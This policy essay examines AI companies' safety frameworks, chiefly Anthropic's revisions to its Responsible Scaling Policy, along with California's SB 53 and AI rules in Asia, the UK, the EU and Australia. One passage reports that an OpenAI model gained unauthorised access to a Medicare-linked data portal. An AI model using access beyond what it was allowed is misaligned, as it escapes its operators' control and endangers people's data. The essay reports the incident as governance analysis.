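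Aviation and nuclear power have accident data that AI lacks, so it is debatable whether AI companies should follow their example. A low score on defining acceptable risk may therefore reflect uncertainty as well as poor management. SaferAI recognises that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

Even so, documents matter when outsiders have little other evidence. A precise commitment lets them see whether a company has broken it. For example, if a framework says the company will halt work when a model completes a particular test, a reader can compare the test result with the company's decision. Almost any decision is consistent with a statement that the company may consider halting when appropriate. Stelling and colleagues therefore conclude that the current frameworks may work better for companies' own learning than for holding companies accountable to outsiders.

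A written threshold can also affect what a company does. OpenAI's restrictions on work with Astra are better evidence of its framework's influence than any score for the framework's wording. But the public can learn more about how dangerous Astra is from OpenAI's tests of the model than from the framework. To find out whether companies with higher-scoring documents act more safely, researchers would have to compare the scores with such evidence across many companies, including how well their safeguards resist attack and whether they delay releases when their rules require it.

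### How companies kept earlier promises

Bengio and colleagues report that companies have fulfilled earlier voluntary commitments unevenly. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored the publicly disclosed behaviour of sixteen companies that had made eight promises to the Biden administration, beginning in July 2023.

OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was just over 50%. The companies did worst on their promise to protect model weights, averaging 17%, with eleven of the sixteen scoring zero.

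This study reflects companies' practice better than a framework score does because it looks for evidence that they have acted, but it can count only what they disclose. A company might protect its weights well and say little about it, since a detailed description could help thieves. The eleven zeros therefore show that the public could not confirm the companies had kept their promise, but do not prove that they had broken it.

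Under Duty VII of the Seoul commitments, companies may withhold details from the public for the same reason, but they should share more with trusted bodies, such as their home governments. A government may therefore know that a company with a public score of zero has strong security. If a company headquartered in another country shares its details only with its own government, neither government can compare the two companies unless they exchange information.

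## How company safety frameworks change, and what the law requires

Any comparison of company safety frameworks can soon go out of date. Anthropic has published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also rewritten their frameworks. The companies promised in Seoul to keep improving their frameworks, but the commitments include no test for whether a change strengthens or weakens one. Several governments now require companies to publish frameworks, and California can fine a company that violates its own framework.

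### Revisions from 2023 to 2025

In its first policy, Anthropic pledged to pause if safeguards were not ready. The policy also set detailed rules for testing, including tests every three months and a sixfold buffer, meant to give warning before larger models became dangerous.

A year later, Anthropic listed the ways it had fallen short. It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities, and the tests for one type of risk had not been designed around the buffer. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

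According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the October 2024 version extended the interval between tests to six months because the shorter one had led teams to favor frequent tests over good ones. It dropped the fixed buffer because the science was not advanced enough to justify a precise number. It also replaced tests chosen in advance with a requirement to argue that a model was far from each threshold. This last change lets the company respond to new dangers, but makes it harder to compare assessments from year to year. The new version also added a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research.

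Two smaller revisions followed in 2025. In March, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could help a state's weapons programme, and dropped a promise to define the tests for the next level of safeguards in advance. In May, it removed sophisticated insiders from the threats its security standard had to stop, and put the standard into use. Anthropic argued that the main biological danger came from large numbers of users getting around a model's safeguards, not from the few employees who might be able to steal the model.

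OpenAI and Google DeepMind moved in opposite directions on manipulation. OpenAI's first framework tracked persuasion as one of its severe risks. The April 2025 version dropped persuasion, which OpenAI said it would handle through other policies. Five months later, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation. In April 2026 it also added lower "tracked" levels, so a model can draw attention before it reaches a critical level.

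### Anthropic drops its pause pledge

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The version of 24 February 2026 no longer contains this commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. It says of these recommendations that Anthropic "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

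For example, the policy now only recommends a level of security that the think tank RAND defined to protect models from very capable attackers. GovAI points out that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing protections. The change concerned the company's plans for more dangerous future models.

Anthropic gave several reasons. Its thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution, but its uncertainty made it hard to persuade others to do the same.

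Anthropic also thought it could not meet some of its future requirements alone. RAND had described the highest of its own security levels as "currently not possible" and likely to need government help, and governments had been slow to act. Anthropic argued that if it paused while less careful developers carried on, those developers would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It could have kept the pledge by defining its higher levels loosely enough to meet easily, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

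The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the change as a matter of trust and asks how far the company broke its promises. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change inside Anthropic, replies that making such specific commitments was a mistake and that aspirational goals work better. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that a board member objected to "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

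The new policy might lead to better decisions, as Karnofsky believes. But a pledge to pause is useful to outsiders because it binds the company when pausing would set it back. If the company can withdraw the pledge as that moment approaches, rivals and governments have less reason to rely on its next pledge.

The rewrite also fits poorly with the Seoul commitments, in which Anthropic promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below its thresholds. Anthropic could reply that the Seoul text lets each company choose what its thresholds measure, and that Anthropic's thresholds now take rivals into account. On that reading, Anthropic has kept its promise, although the promise now requires something different.

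### What replaced the pledge

Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it judges whether, overall, the benefits of its models justify the risks. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals and grades its own progress. These goals are not binding, but they can still produce results. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company completed one on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, by building an automated system to look for ways around its biological weapons filters. The system was meant to find everything that outsiders had found for rewards.

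The policy still contains some promises to delay, but they depend on competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clearly no rival will soon have one | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained |
| All rivals with such models can make that argument for their own | To match or exceed their overall protection, and to delay until it can |
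| A rival has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Anthropic makes no promise to delay if a close rival has weak safeguards, which is the situation most likely to cause a race to the bottom. The first two promises also require strong evidence about other companies' models and safeguards. Anthropic admits it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in. Comparable safety reports would therefore make the promises easier to apply.

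A company can also be more cautious than its policy requires. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause did not cover development. In an essay that month, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the company's chief executive, Amodei (2026), called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but argued for slowing down. The decision to pause releases counts against the view that Anthropic gave up caution when it gave up the pledge, though outsiders could not have predicted it from the written policy.

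A risk category can disappear from one company document and remain in another, as hacking did at Anthropic. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) lists a description of dangerous hacking ability from Anthropic's May 2025 policy, with no risk level attached. The February 2026 policy dropped the category, but the paper also lists levels of hacking risk from Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document the company uses to meet legal requirements, so someone comparing companies would have to know which document to read.

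### A threshold that changed as models approached it

Anthropic has repeatedly revised its threshold for automated research. In early February 2026, it decided that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed the threshold then in force, but said that ruling this out took more subjective judgement than it liked. Later that month, its rewritten policy set the threshold at the point where a model could compress two years of AI progress into one, based on the pace of progress from 2018 to 2024.

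This could mean that AI doubles researchers' productivity or that it doubles the speed at which AI itself improves. In April, Anthropic said it meant the second. Under its July wording, AI that only offsets a slowdown in progress does not cross the threshold. Suppose AI used to improve by 10 points a year on some scale, but easy improvements run out and human researchers alone would now manage only 5. If AI tools bring the rate back up to 10, they have doubled the speed of progress compared with what it would otherwise have been, but progress is no faster than before.

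Anthropic reasoned that the threshold should detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and that steady progress is not a sign of it. This aim is reasonable, but it means a company could depend heavily on AI for its research without crossing the threshold. The wording also affects outside scrutiny, because Anthropic must have at least one external reviewer assess the public Risk Report if a model crosses this threshold and the report leaves out important information.

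Anthropic's safety document for the model Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, said that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, Anthropic told investors in a regulatory filing that the company had met the threshold, based on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, since the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research is heading. But a reader who saw only one would misunderstand the company's position.

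### How to tell learning from weakening

One way to classify a revision is to apply the old and new versions to the same model. If the new version permits something the old one prohibited, the company has loosened its rules. This is not necessarily a mistake, because the old rule may have been based on a false belief about the danger. The table shows five of Anthropic's changes and the company's reasons for them.

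| Change | Effect | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tests every six months instead of three (2024) | Looser | The short interval led to rushed tests |
| Threshold for AI that speeds up AI research (2024) | Stricter | Rapid progress could outpace efforts to assess new risks |
| Sophisticated insiders left out of the security standard (2025) | Looser | Theft by insiders added little to the main danger |
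| Pause pledge dropped (2026) | Looser | Less careful rivals might not pause |
| Regular Risk Reports (2026) | Stricter | An earlier report had proved useful |

One way to judge the looser rules is to ask whether the reason for each would still apply if the company had no rivals. Rushed tests would be bad for any company, so the longer interval looks like a lesson from experience, although it also eased a deadline that Anthropic had just missed. The argument about insiders does not depend on rivals either, but outsiders cannot easily check it. The main argument for dropping the pause pledge depends entirely on competition. Anthropic had learned something about its strategy, but it had not found that the models were less dangerous.

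Anthropic's discovery that tests were ambiguous is harder to classify. The company did learn that it could not measure risk as well as it had hoped, but that alone is a reason for wider safety margins. It supports a looser promise only when combined with the argument about rivals.

### Marginal-risk clauses and the rising baseline

Companies differ in how they write marginal-risk clauses, which compare a model with those already available. Under Amazon's hacking threshold, a model's help counts only if it goes beyond "other publicly available research or tools". OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as long as OpenAI says so publicly and does not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

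Each release can raise the baseline risk against which the next one is judged. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1%, companies accept any new model that adds no more than 0.2 percentage points to the risk from the models already available, and each new model adds exactly that much.

| Models released | Yearly risk | Added by the latest model | Added since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
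| 0 | 1.0% | – | – |
| 1 | 1.2% | 0.2 points | 0.2 points |
| 2 | 1.4% | 0.2 points | 0.4 points |
| 3 | 1.6% | 0.2 points | 0.6 points |
| 10 | 3.0% | 0.2 points | 2.0 points |

Every model passes, but after ten releases the risk has tripled. This can happen even if the companies are careful and honest, and even if each model comes from a different company. If the companies had instead limited the total increase since the start to 0.5 points, the third model would have failed.

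The argument for these clauses is that withholding a model achieves little when a rival offers the same ability. Suppose 200 criminals would use Company A's new model, but 190 of them would switch to Company B's equally capable one if A withheld it. Company A would give up all the model's benefits to stop ten criminals. The argument is strong if B's model is already on sale and nobody can recall it.

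However, the argument holds only if the rival's model is equally capable and its safeguards are equally weak. If Company B's safeguards stopped 80% of the criminals who switched, they would stop 152 of the 190. Company A would then stop 162 criminals by withholding its model, instead of ten. If B's model were still three months from release, A could also give banks and software makers three months to prepare.

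The defence can also be circular. Company A may release its model because Company B is about to release one, while B releases its own because of A. Each is right that holding back alone would achieve little, but if both held back, they could prevent most of the harm. Anthropic's definition refers to risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems", but a rival's release is avoidable if the rival is waiting to see what Anthropic does.

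If this kind of argument plays a major role in Anthropic's decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must both approve the Risk Report. The report must compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with those of its rivals, and the company has promised to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms. Readers need the absolute figure to notice a rising baseline, because a company in the example that reported only "0.2 points" would give the same figure for the first model and the tenth.

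### What California's SB 53 requires

California's governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 and signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The law's main duties apply to "large frontier developers". These are companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), such a company must:

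- publish a framework that describes, among other things, its thresholds, safeguards, use of outside assessors and security for model weights
- follow that framework and review it at least once a year
- publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days
- publish summaries of its risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model
- regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally.

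Companies must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state's Attorney General can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation, including for failing to follow its own framework.

The law defines catastrophic risk for every company as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, or certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight. But each company still decides which abilities create such a risk, how to test for them and how strong its safeguards must be, so two companies could comply with the law while setting very different thresholds for the same catastrophe.

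SB 53 also sets part of the baseline. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes the risk from information that people can already get in a similar form from a source other than an AI foundation model. A company therefore cannot dismiss the risk from its model's instructions for making a weapon by pointing out that a rival's model gives them too. The exclusion covers only information, so it does not settle how to judge a model that carries out cyberattacks by itself.

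The rule on changes makes revisions visible but does not prevent them. A company could weaken its framework on Monday and on Tuesday release a model that the old version would have blocked. It would have until the following month to publish the new version, and the law does not explicitly require it to follow the old one in the meantime. Its justification for the change could simply be that rivals have moved ahead. Anthropic sets itself a stricter deadline, promising to publish each new version by the day it takes effect.

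### Who checks compliance in California

*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, argues that the law provides no systematic way to verify that companies follow their written frameworks. The Attorney General would have to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and suspicion. The law does protect employees who report serious dangers or violations, but they may not recognise a violation if their company's framework is unclear.

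No state body has the power to settle what a company's thresholds should mean. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that legislators removed a provision letting the Attorney General make rules. The Department of Technology will instead recommend updates to definitions, such as "frontier model", that determine which companies and models the law covers.

In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published *Trust but Verify*, a guide to putting such laws into practice. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue that California should trust companies to design their own risk management, because they have most of the expertise, while public bodies check their claims. They expect the law to produce evidence for better rules later, but they list basic choices California has yet to make, including how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort through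 incident reports. They also want the state to get better at evaluating models. One of the writers has since joined Anthropic and another the Office of Emergency Services, so the group knows the practical problems well but has ties to both industry and government.

Evidence on how the law works in practice will come slowly. The first official summaries of safety incidents and whistleblower reports are due from January 2027. Because the summaries will be anonymous and combined, readers may learn how many incidents companies report but will not be able to compare companies.

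### New York, Illinois and the European Union

Other governments have made similar choices. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compares nine laws, bills and voluntary texts. All nine call for a safety framework, published in some form, along with risk assessment and measures to reduce the risk. The shared elements do not include a common threshold for dangerous abilities.

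| Text | Role of outside evaluators | Other differences |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Optional, but the company must disclose whether it used them | 15 days to report most serious incidents; protection for whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act, as signed | Optional, with disclosure | 72 hours to report incidents; no protection for whistleblowers |
| Illinois's S.B. 315 | Mandatory | Otherwise similar to the California and New York laws |
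| Safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice | The EU AI Act itself does not require them | Covers more models and a wider range of risks |

New York's RAISE Act changed considerably before the governor signed it in December 2025. According to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, the version that legislators passed that June prohibited a company from deploying a model that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". That ban would have given courts a reason to develop a common idea of what is too dangerous, although they would have had to work out what "unreasonable" meant. CSIS describes the signed law as much lighter than California's vetoed bill and, like SB 53, focused on disclosure. An early version of the RAISE Act had also required outside evaluation, which met fierce opposition.

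Illinois kept that requirement, which could make companies easier to compare, because an evaluator who works for several of them can see how their tests differ. But as with the audits under the White House accord, this benefit is lost if the evaluator checks each company only against its own rules.

The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers of general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and officials can also designate smaller models as posing this risk. The risks include large-scale manipulation and violations of rights, so a company may have to assess manipulation for Europe but not for California. If it publishes a separate document for each, a reader could mistake the difference between the laws for a change in the company's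 view of the danger.

### The objection that the law rewards vague rules

If the state punishes a company for breaking its own rules, the company has a reason to write rules that are hard to break. Suppose Company A promises to try every attack ten times and to withhold any model that fails more than 5% of its tests. Company B promises to test "as appropriate" and to "consider" a delay. Each then releases a model that fails 9% of its tests. Company A has broken its framework and could pay up to $1 million. Company B has probably complied, although its model is no safer.

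Anthropic's early experience makes the objection plausible. Its tests counted as three days late only because its policy set a deadline. If SB 53 had applied to that policy, the delay could have been a violation, while a company that had promised to test "regularly" would not have faced that risk. A careful lawyer might have advised Anthropic to remove the deadline.

The size of the fine weakens the objection. Suppose Company A makes 20 precise promises and has a 5% chance of breaking each one in a given year. It can expect about one violation a year, which would cost at most $1 million. The law applies only to companies with revenue above $500 million, so this is less than 0.2% of revenue. A company whose clear policy guides staff or reassures customers would probably accept that cost. But a fine this small also does little to make companies keep their promises. Larger fines would enforce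 precise promises better, but they would also give companies more reason to avoid making them.

Companies had vague frameworks before SB 53, including those that Stelling and colleagues scored, so the law cannot be the only cause of the vagueness. Anthropic says it moved to non-binding goals mainly because of competition and uncertain science. But it now keeps its most ambitious recommendations apart from its commitments and handles many legal duties in a separate compliance document. A company worried about fines might make the same arrangement.

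SB 53 limits vagueness somewhat. A framework must describe how the company defines and assesses its thresholds, and the state can fine a company for publishing a document that does not meet the law's requirements. But the description can be quite general. California could reduce the advantage of vague rules by requiring every framework to name its tests, the number of trials and the result that would trigger action. Company B would then have to choose a number before releasing its model. It could still choose 10% where Company A chose 5%, but readers could see the difference.

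## How countries apply shared AI principles

Countries cannot be fined for ignoring the OECD AI Principles, whereas California can fine companies that break their own safety frameworks. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) contains five principles for everyone who builds or runs AI systems and five recommendations for governments. It was the first AI standard agreed between governments. According to the OECD's *Evolving with innovation*, 47 jurisdictions, including the European Union, endorse it. In June 2019, G20 leaders, including those of the United States and China, welcomed a version drawn from it.

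Governments with very different politics could agree on the text partly because it is general. The principle on robustness, security and safety, number 1.4, shows how much they still had to decide. It has three parts:

- AI systems should work appropriately throughout their lives, including under foreseeable misuse, and should not pose "unreasonable" safety or security risks.
- People should be able to override, repair or safely retire a system that risks causing "undue harm" or behaves in undesired ways.
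- Where technically feasible, there should be ways to protect the integrity of information while respecting freedom of expression, as the OECD's *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)* sets out.

Each government has to decide for itself which risks are unreasonable and how much harm is undue. The OECD also changed the principle in May 2024, adding the part about overriding and retiring systems, so a country that copied the 2019 version could lack that part without having misread the principle.

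### One principle in South Korea, Japan and Singapore

South Korea turned much of the principle into law. Its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters. Developers of "high-performance" AI, defined as systems trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, must manage risks and protect users throughout a system's life. For "high-impact" AI, which covers uses such as health care and hiring, companies must set up a way for people to intervene, plan how to protect users, and document what they have done, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* notes that one system can fall into both categories.

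Sources also disagree about what the threshold of 10²⁶ operations measures. Cooley reports it as the total used in training, which follows the ministry's notice, while the Stimson Center describes it as operations per second. A company that trained a model for 100 days would reach the total at about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, so the Stimson Center's reading sets the threshold more than eight million times higher. A company that relied on that reading would conclude that the duties applied to nobody.

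The duties also have little force so far. The largest fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any. The EU's duties for the most capable general-purpose models had already started to apply in August 2025, although South Korean officials presented their safety rules for frontier AI as the first in the world (Jie, 2026, *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*).

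Japan kept the principle as guidance. Under its AI Promotion Act of 2025, companies must try to cooperate with government policy, and the government can investigate harmful cases and give advice but cannot impose fines. The details are in the government's voluntary AI Guidelines for Business, which list safety and security as separate principles. Product liability and criminal laws still apply to AI.

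Singapore has no general AI law either, but companies can test themselves with its AI Verify toolkit, which divides the OECD's single principle into safety, security and robustness. Software measures robustness, for example by checking whether slight changes to the input change a system's answers. For safety and security, companies work through a checklist of their own procedures. AI Verify has no pass mark, so two companies can publish completed reports with very different results. Singapore does have one related compulsory rule, which since 2024 has banned realistic digital fakes of candidates during elections.

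| Part of Principle 1.4 | South Korea | Japan | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe throughout its life | Duty for high-performance and high-impact AI | Guidance | Guidance and voluntary tests |
| People can override, repair or retire it | Duty to allow human intervention in high-impact AI | Guidance | Guidance |
| Integrity of information | Duty to label AI-generated content | Guidance | Guidance, plus a ban on fakes of election candidates |

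Korean law applies only part of the OECD principle. The OECD's text covers every AI system, but a Korean developer whose model is neither high-performance nor high-impact has no comparable safety duty under the Act. Jurisdictions also diverge in how they treat the same model. Suppose a developer uses 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model that turns out to be good at breaking into networks. The model would fall below South Korea's training-compute threshold but above the EU's, which is 10²⁵. In Japan and Singapore, the developer would decide for itself how to follow the guidance.

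These texts show that a report of compliance with Principle 1.4 means little until the reader knows which country's version the company followed. Like companies' frameworks, they cannot show where AI is safest in practice.

### The UK's regulators

The UK left its existing regulators to interpret the principles. A government white paper of March 2023 set out five for the whole economy: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and the ability to contest a decision and obtain redress. Regulators were to apply them in their own fields, using the powers they already had. The government passed no AI law and created no AI regulator.

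In February 2024, ministers asked the main regulators to publish their approaches by the end of April. The published approaches show that the regulators understood the first principle differently.

| Regulator | What safety and robustness mainly meant | How it planned to apply them |
|---|---|---|
| Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency | Medical devices that are safe for patients | Device law, with many AI products moving into classes that need independent approval |
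| Financial Conduct Authority | Firms that act with care and can keep their services running | Its existing rules for firms |
| Information Commissioner's Office | Personal data that stays secure | Data protection law |
| Health and Safety Executive | Work that does not injure people | Risk assessments, and controls as far as reasonably practicable |

Most of this variation is justified, because a faulty scanner and a faulty loan model cause different kinds of harm. But the regulators' fields overlap, so two regulators can apply the same principle to the same system and reach different conclusions. Suppose an attacker tricks a bank's AI assistant into revealing customers' account details, and the bank restores the service within an hour. The financial regulator might be satisfied with the bank's resilience, while the data regulator might conclude that the assistant was never secure.

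A central team in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology was supposed to limit such conflicts. It monitored risks across the economy, looked for gaps between regulators and issued guidance on the principles. But the guidance was voluntary, and the team could not overrule an independent regulator. The white paper had suggested a legal duty for regulators to have regard to the principles, but the government never introduced one. For a time, four regulators also ran a joint advice service, where companies could get one answer to a question that involved more than one of them.

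The largest gap in the UK's approach concerned general-purpose models. No sector's regulator is clearly responsible for checking whether such a model could help someone build a weapon, because the company that trains it is not a bank, a hospital or a maker of medical devices. The government acknowledged in 2024 that these models were a challenge for its approach and would eventually need binding rules. The AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models from the leading companies but has no power to block one.

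Prime Minister Andy Burnham has since moved coordination closer to his office. In July 2026 he broke up the technology department, and a new AI Taskforce that reports to him took over responsibility for the institute, according to Verdantix's *Andy Burnham Has Centralized AI Policy Within His Office* (2026). On 30 November he announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. These changes may help ministers agree, but they give nobody new authority over how regulators interpret the five principles.

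On the same day, Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which the UK hopes to agree during its 2027 G20 presidency. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails. People must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public must be able to trust that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

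The guardrails contain no thresholds, but the AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Those standards will matter more than the guardrails if they specify what an expert has to check. For now, the compact is only a proposal. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants an international agreement before it introduces a national AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger domestic oversight. Waiting would spare British companies a national rule that the UK might soon have to rewrite, but it also leaves the gap for general-purpose models open during the negotiations.

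### One EU law and 27 countries

The EU AI Act is much more detailed than the OECD's principles, and it applies directly in all 27 member states. High-risk systems must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and their human overseers must be able to stop them. National parliaments cannot turn these duties into guidance, the way Japan did with its version of the OECD principles, but member states still do much of the enforcement.

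| Task | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Supervising general-purpose models | The European Commission, through its AI Office |
| Checking most high-risk systems, such as hiring tools | National market surveillance authorities |
| Approving the bodies that certify some products | National notifying authorities |
| Setting fines | Each country, below limits in the Act; the Commission for general-purpose models |
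| Coordinating | A board of national representatives, with the AI Office |

The Act also has a procedure for resolving disagreements, which the OECD and the UK's central team lack. Suppose the French authority finds that a hiring tool is dangerously unreliable and takes it off the market. It must inform the Commission and the other countries, which have three months to object. If nobody does, the measure counts as justified and the other countries must act against the tool too. If someone objects, the Commission decides within six months. One strict authority can therefore correct lenient readings in the other 26 countries. But the procedure begins only when an authority acts, so it can't correct a lenient reading that all the countries share.

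Countries were supposed to appoint their authorities by 2 August 2025, and many missed the deadline. Those that moved early chose different structures. Denmark put its digital government agency in charge. Italy gave the main roles to its digital and cybersecurity agencies, while Ireland named 15 existing bodies in September 2025 and planned a central office to coordinate them. A cybersecurity agency and a workplace regulator may check the same hiring tool for different problems, and a country without an authority would have nobody to check it.

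In 2026 the EU postponed the main duties for high-risk AI systems. The duties for uses such as hiring moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, moved from August 2027 to August 2028. The delay could make enforcement more consistent, because it gives countries that are behind schedule time to appoint and train their authorities, and the technical standards that explain what "appropriate" robustness means should be ready when the duties apply. Without the delay, each authority would have had to come up with its own interpretation, and some might have kept theirs after the standards arrived.

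The delay also makes application of the Act less consistent. The Act generally does not apply to high-risk systems that companies put on the market before the duties start, unless they later change the design significantly. A hiring tool that goes on sale in November 2027 can therefore be exempt from duties that apply to an identical tool sold two months later. Sixteen more months of sales will increase the number of exempt systems. In its proposal for the changes, the Commission also sought to bring more systems under the AI Office, especially those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. That would leave fewer cases in which 27 countries have to interpret the same words.

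### What the Hiroshima reports allow readers to compare

Companies that report under the G7's Hiroshima AI Process fill in a questionnaire, which the OECD has published since February 2025. According to the OECD's *AI Risk & Accountability* page, the aim is to make the measures companies take to reduce risk transparent and comparable.

The questionnaire's seven parts range from identifying risks and securing information to labelling AI-generated content and investing in safety research. Every company answers the same questions, so readers can quickly see which companies mention outside testing or a process for handling incidents. Most of the answers are free text, however, and one of the first questions is how the company defines unreasonable risk, so the questionnaire records each company's interpretation without setting a common one.

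Two companies could both answer that they red-team their models before release, even if one has two employees spend a day on it and the other has an outside team spend a month. Unless they volunteer these details, their answers look alike. The reports are also voluntary, and no outsider has to verify them. This helps explain why Bengio and colleagues found such variation among the reports.

### The 2026 declarations

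In 2026 governments began to ask for more than reports. The leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), published on 21 September. The list stayed open, and by the next day it included 21 countries, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

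The signatories want companies to adopt safety protocols with "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation". They want governments to coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They ask members of the United Nations to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring countries together when a model crosses a capability threshold. The signatories do not say in the call who would make the tests mandatory or what the thresholds would be. Singapore signed the call although its own AI tests are voluntary, so it will have to either change its approach or interpret "mandatory" to mean that companies impose the tests on themselves.

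Seven weeks later, nine countries and nine companies signed the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The countries included the UK, France, Canada and Japan, and the companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. The declaration addresses comparability more directly than the earlier texts. The signatories agreed to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publish their non-sensitive evaluation findings "in a standardized format", and create a shared public repository. They also see a role for the international network in which national AI institutes test models together.

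The declaration leaves the final interpretation to each country. The signatories promise strict compliance with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", so Japan could recognise a voluntary guideline while France applies the EU's law. Companies are to support independent evaluation only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A common format would still be an advance, because readers could see two countries' findings side by side even if the countries drew different conclusions. It will help less if the countries report results from different tests.

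Neither the United States nor China signed either text, although many of the leading developers are based there. The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026) questions whether global rules can work without them, and Krasodomski's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the Manchester Compact needs both. The G20's most recent AI text, *The G20 AI Prosperity Objectives* (US Department of Commerce, 2026), does little to advance global rules. It relies on voluntary support from companies and research organisations, and its goals include sharing information about how AI is changing jobs.

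### Australia's change of course

Australia changed how it applied the OECD's AI principles twice in under two years, while their text stayed the same. According to the law firm Lander & Rogers, the government proposed mandatory guardrails for AI in September 2024, preferred a light-touch approach by 2025, and returned to regulation in July 2026. During the light-touch period, the Productivity Commission, a government advisory body, recommended against mandatory guardrails because they might discourage innovation, according to White & Case's *Australian AI Update*.

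In June 2026 an OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to a data portal linked to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI reported the incident, and in September the government commissioned a review. On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations and announced mandatory standards for frontier AI companies that operate in Australia. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) lists the requirements, which include independent evaluation of models, security controls at every stage of development and use, and rapid reporting of incidents. A new regulator will be able to impose significant penalties. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* adds that companies will have to carry out risk assessments and keep disclosing their safety frameworks.

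These standards are not yet law. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*, expects legislation in early 2027. EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026), however, reports that the government has set no date for introducing it. The standards' aims are close to those of the September call, which Albanese signed. The government has yet to settle details, such as who qualifies as an independent evaluator and which tests count, that will determine whether Australia's assessments are comparable with anyone else's.

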